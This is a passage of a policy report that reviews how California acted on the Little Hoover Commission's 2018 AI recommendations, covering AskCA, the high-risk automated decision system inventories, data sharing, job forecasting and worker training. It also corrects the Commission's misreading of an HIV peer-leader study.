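The Commission also wanted basic AI training for all state employees. Brian Justie, a researcher at the UCLA Labor Center, called this "divorced from reality". He argued that there was little evidence AI would make government more efficient and that workers could lose their jobs because of it. His point about evidence is a good reason to test a tool before giving it to everyone, which was the purpose of the 2018 demonstration projects. It is a weaker argument against training, since employees who understand AI are better able to spot its mistakes.

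The Commission scheduled a hearing for August 27, 2026 to review what the state had done about the nine recommendations. By then progress was uneven. In his March order, Newsom had told agencies to make it easier for employees to use approved generative AI tools, and he had started work on new purchasing rules. But his December 2025 announcement did not give the Innovation Council power to oversee how agencies use AI. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration (2026) had put an update on AI pilots and purchasing on its April 28 agenda, alongside local government funding and broadband. This provided some oversight, but much less than a committee devoted to AI could.

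The computing center was further from being built. Commissioner David Beier compared it to the National Institutes of Health, which does its own research and funds universities. He wanted universities, nonprofits and startups to be able to use the state's computers. On December 1, 2026, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* reported that the CalComputer Consortium was still preparing an assessment of the computing resources California already had.

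In 2018 the Commission advised the state to learn about AI "long before taking permanent and disruptive action", and the 2024 report took no position on regulating AI companies. By October 2026 Newsom's AI policies included SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies, and SB 813, which set up a way to certify independent organizations that check AI systems. California had begun to regulate the companies, while the law still called only for its own agencies to "consider" how they might use generative AI.

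## What did the report want for public services, data and workers, and what came of it?

The Little Hoover Commission wanted California to use AI to improve public services and to find out how AI was affecting jobs. It described many possible services but backed no particular project. In May 2026, more than seven years later, Governor Newsom ordered something close to its plan for better job data. The Legislature had by then required a yearly list of the state's riskiest decision software, but the first list, published in January 2025, was empty.

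### Promising services, and one number checked

The Little Hoover Commission collected examples of uses for AI. Software could predict when and where forest fires would start, drones could spot small fires early, and a NASA tool could track firefighters and warn them of hazards. In health care, AI could help doctors read X-rays and mammograms. Schools in Tacoma, Washington, used AI to find students who needed help, and the graduation rate rose by nearly 30 percent within a few years. A Microsoft executive provided the Tacoma example, and the Commission did not compare Tacoma with districts that didn't use AI.

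The Commission raised questions for the Governor and Legislature, such as which social needs suited AI and whether the state should help pay for partnerships, but it did "not urge any specific public private partnership" in these areas. That caution was sensible because the Commission had not tested any of its examples, but it left the new Governor without a first project.

One example shows why the caution was wise. Researchers at the University of Southern California used an algorithm to choose which homeless youth to train as peer leaders, who then encouraged their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV. Health workers usually pick the most popular people, but the algorithm used a partial map of friendships to pick a group who could together reach as many others as possible. The Commission reported that, compared with traditional methods, this made homeless youth 2.2 times more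 likely to have taken an HIV test in the past six months. Its source was January 2018 testimony from the project's two leaders, Eric Rice and Milind Tambe.

The published results don't support that claim. In *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) followed 62 youth at one center. Among the 38 who stayed to the end, the share with a recent test rose from 57.9 to 76.3 percent in three months, an increase by a factor of about 1.3. The *odds* of having had a recent test (the share with one divided by the share without) rose by a factor of about 2.3, so the claim may come from misreading an odds ratio as "times more likely". The pilot also had no comparison group, so it could not show that the algorithm beat traditional methods.

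The full trial did have comparison groups. Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, studied 714 youth at three centers in Los Angeles. One group had leaders chosen by the algorithm, one had popular leaders, and one had no leaders. HIV testing rose in all three, with no significant advantage for the algorithm. After three months, 75 percent of the algorithm's group had taken a recent test, compared with 74 percent of the group with popular leaders and 83 percent of the group with none. An advantage of 2.2 times was impossible, because 2.2 times 74 percent is more than 100 percent. The Commission could not have known these results, since the researchers were still recruiting in October 2018.

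Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, found that youth in the group whose peer leaders were chosen by the algorithm had 31 percent lower odds of anal sex without a condom than youth with no peer leaders. The group whose leaders were chosen by popularity had 20 percent lower odds, which was not statistically significant. The margins of error around the two figures overlap heavily, more than 40 percent of participants missed the three-month survey, and the researchers could not assign individuals to groups at random. The program may well have helped, but there is only weak evidence that the algorithm chose better leaders than popularity did.

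### Assistants for staff and the public

The state has since built AI assistants that answer questions, Poppy for state employees and AskCA for everyone else. The Commission has also examined one service more closely in a report on AI and food aid.

Governor Newsom opened AskCA, an AI tool, to public testers on September 9, 2026. It helps people find state and local services after a fire, or when they are looking for work or starting a business. The idea came out of the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, according to the Governor of California's *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (2026). The Commission had imagined using AI to predict fires rather than to help people after them. The state's Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

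Early testers of AskCA included more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 other users. That is enough people to find confusing wording and common mistakes, but the number of testers doesn't show how often the answers are right, which matters when someone who has lost a house asks about a deadline for aid. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that lends technology volunteers to governments, designed tests of whether AskCA draws on real government sources and answers accurately. Stanford's RegLab is also helping to measure its performance. This work is close to what the Commission wanted from its outside experts, and publishing an error rate would make it much more useful.

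### The list of high-risk systems

A wrong score in a prison or benefits office can do much more harm than a wrong answer from AskCA, which is usually only a nuisance. Until recently, the state had no list of the programs that produce such scores.

Newsom signed AB 302, which requires one, in October 2023. The Department of Technology must make an inventory every year of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, and report it to the Legislature until 2029. The law defines these systems in two steps:

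- **An automated decision system** uses machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. The output helps people make a decision, or replaces their judgment, and materially affects someone. Spam filters, calculators and databases do not count.
- **It is high-risk** if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The law's examples are decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

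A system can therefore be high-risk even if a person always makes the final decision. COMPAS, the program the Commission found in the state's prisons in 2018, easily fits this definition.

According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), no agency reported a high-risk system in the first inventory. The department asked 204 agencies and 198 answered, including the corrections department, the parole board and the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance. The Commission's 2018 survey had suffered from too few replies, but this inventory was badly wrong even with a 97 percent response rate.

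The news organization CalMatters called the result surprising in a story carried by Stocktonia (2026), noting that the corrections department had already reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. In the last week of 2020, EDD's anti-fraud software had also held up benefits for 600,000 people.

The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists eight systems, six of them in use:

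| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs, such as drug treatment, to guide their rehabilitation |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release to parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends how to respond to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole |
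| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | EDD | Ranks unemployment claims by their risk of fraud |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer (in development) | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children |
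| Custom GPT for job applications (dropped in October 2025) | California State University | Helped find applicants who met the minimum qualifications |

Johnson (2026) reported in *California admits using high-risk AI* that the count rose because the state had failed to report systems it was using the year before, not because it had just bought six.

The department had also changed its methods. In the first round, it put the definition on the form, sent weekly reminders and accepted the answers. In the second, it interviewed the agencies that reported high-risk systems and let others add one after the deadline. The interviews could only confirm or remove systems already reported, and they led six agencies to withdraw seven systems, including traffic research tools and a cybersecurity program. Most of the increase must therefore have come from agencies changing their own answers. The department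 does not explain why they did so, though the press coverage may have contributed.

The inventory still depends on each agency's judgment of its own software, so an unreported system will probably stay off the list. The department could fix much of this by interviewing a sample of the agencies that report nothing, starting with those that police, tax or pay benefits to large numbers of people.

The California Department of Technology treats tax systems as outside the six areas in the law's definition. But the law introduces those areas with "including", so they are examples, and the department accepted unemployment benefits and cannabis packaging, which aren't on the list either. A program that chose people for tax audits could affect them at least as much as one that checks packaging.

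The entries are still useful for checking the Commission's 2018 statement that the corrections department and the parole board used COMPAS to decide whether to parole prisoners. The department now describes COMPAS as a way to plan rehabilitation and relies mainly on the Static Risk Assessment to predict risk. The parole board reported no high-risk systems. Either the state's use of COMPAS has changed or the Commission described it loosely.

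The Static Risk Assessment may now deserve more attention than COMPAS. A person with the top score of 5 cannot join the state's community reentry programs and faces "High Control" supervision on parole. The score predicts arrests rather than convictions, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. Corrections staff can override COMPAS, but the department cannot change an automated Static Risk Assessment score. Someone who thinks the score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. An appeal could correct a mistake in the record, but it does not help someone whose record is accurate and whose score is misleading.

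### Sharing the state's data

In Recommendation 6, the Commission called for the state to improve its data on jobs and skills and then use it more widely. It wanted data to be "widely and easily shared" within government by default, "provided privacy is assured". A similar default would apply to companies when the benefits exceeded the risks and the state had rules and compliance systems to protect privacy.

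Under the presumption, the agency holding the data would have to justify withholding it. Suppose a community college is deciding whether to train more paralegals and wants to know what last year's graduates earn. EDD would have to share its wage records or explain why it could not protect people's privacy, whereas without the presumption the college would have to persuade EDD to share them.

The Commission did not decide who would settle a disagreement between the two, or what "assured" meant. Removing names might not be enough to protect privacy. If only one graduate had moved to a small county, a table of average pay by county would reveal that person's salary. State policy also cannot override confidentiality laws, so in some cases the presumption would have made no difference.

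Sharing data with companies raises a harder problem, because the Commission did not specify whose benefits should count or who would weigh them. Technology companies had been lobbying for more government data, arguing that broader data would make AI less biased. That can be true, but they would also profit from it. The 2018 report includes the cautionary case of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, which obtained sensitive records from British hospitals to develop a health app. Nobody had asked the patients for consent, and the arrangement broke privacy law. The people running the project could easily have believed that its benefits exceeded its risks.

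The issue of sharing data between departments is likely to return. In May 2026 Newsom ordered a single online platform to help Californians find every social service they may qualify for. The platform would work much better if departments shared what they knew about each applicant, but that sharing would also make it risky.

### Counting the jobs that AI changes

Recommendation 9 dealt with a problem in the state's job forecasts. Paralegals are a useful example, because the Commission thought automation could affect their work. Suppose law firms in San Francisco start using AI to review documents and hire fewer of them. EDD could miss this in several ways:

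1. **The forecast assumes that old trends continue.** EDD uses software from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics for its two-year and ten-year projections. The federal model assumes that broad social trends will continue and that the supply of workers will match demand. It takes account of older automation, such as cash machines, but not of large changes from smarter machines. If paralegal jobs grew over the past decade, it will tend to predict more growth.
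2. **Many of the best-informed firms don't answer.** EDD gets some of its data from voluntary surveys of employers, and many technology companies skip them. The company selling the document software may know more than anyone about which tasks it replaces.
3. **The surveys don't ask about automation.** Even a law firm that replies would report how many people it employs, not why it employs fewer.
4. **Nobody at EDD has the job of finding out why.** In 2018 it had no separate unit to study why occupations in California had changed.

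The Commission suggested that the state consider requiring EDD to add its own survey to the federal one, with questions about automation and AI. It also wanted the state to break down their effects by region, county, industry, income group, education, age and gender.

The extra survey would fix the third problem and help with the fourth. But the Commission did not propose requiring employers to reply, and a longer questionnaire might discourage more of them from replying. The detailed breakdown would also need a very large number of replies. California has 58 counties, so splitting the results by county and just 20 industries would create 1,160 groups, before any split by age or gender. Many of those groups would contain too few employers to give a reliable figure.

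Solving the first problem requires a different forecasting model. The Commission found one possible solution in Washington State, whose employment department built its own model and still met the federal reporting rules. It found another in California's community colleges, whose research centers adjusted the state's projections by surveying and talking to employers. Expanding the centers' role would have required a law. Both ideas appear in the 2018 report but not in Recommendation 9, and either would probably have improved the forecasts more than an extra survey alone.

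Newsom took up the problem on May 21, 2026, in Executive Order N-6-26. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), the order calls for a dashboard of AI's impact across industries and a report on early signs of job disruption. It also requires the state's monthly jobs report to include feedback from businesses on how technology affects their decisions about workers. This is the closest the state has come to the Commission's survey. But the order does not show that EDD has started gathering this information, or that the firms that ignored its earlier surveys will answer.

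The order also gave state agencies 180 days, until November 17, to recommend changes to the law that requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Better notices would help when a company dismisses many people at once, but they wouldn't cover the San Francisco law firms, which stopped hiring without laying anyone off. EDD could use the feedback from businesses to identify such cases if it asks about jobs that employers chose not to fill.

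### Preparing workers

Recommendation 5, one of the three broader recommendations, was for a joint plan by the state, schools and training providers. The plan would have widened access to computer science and made ethics a core part of AI education. The planners would have consulted employers, workers and unions. The state, which had more than 232,000 employees, would have set an example by starting apprenticeships early.

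Recommendation 5 names the University of California and the California State University but not the community colleges, which taught more than 2.1 million students. The omission is odd because the Commission had found that no community college offered an associate degree in AI and that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the system's website returned no results. The colleges might count as publicly funded training providers, but they needed a leading role in the plan.

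Recommendation 8 called for encouraging AI investment and research, but the Commission did not propose a tax credit, a grant program or a sum of money, so it is hard to say what would have counted as carrying it out. Private investment needed little encouragement. By May 2026, the Governor's office counted 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California.

Recommendation 10, on apprenticeships and other training, covered private companies as well as state and local government. It had no target or budget either. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission made a more practical suggestion, taken from Atkinson, that the state clearly tell people applying for unemployment insurance that they can keep their benefits while they take approved training. This would have cost little and reached people when they needed it.

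Newsom's first major response on jobs was the Future of Work Commission, which he created in August 2019 and cited two months later when he vetoed AB 594. James Manyika, the lead author of the McKinsey studies behind the Little Hoover Commission's job estimates, helped lead the new commission. The Future of Work Commission's final report, in March 2021, was mostly about low pay, weak benefits and the quality of jobs. It addressed Bernhardt's concerns more than the retraining of workers displaced by AI.

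The May 2026 order returns to training, calling for more on-the-job training, more preparation for AI in higher education, and a "playbook" for modernizing job training and connecting displaced workers with it. It also goes beyond the 2018 report by having agencies review severance pay and ways for workers to own part of the companies they work for. These could help people for whom retraining comes too late or leads to a worse job. For now, though, the order mostly lists things for agencies to study, and a displaced paralegal would still need a place in a training program and an income while attending it.
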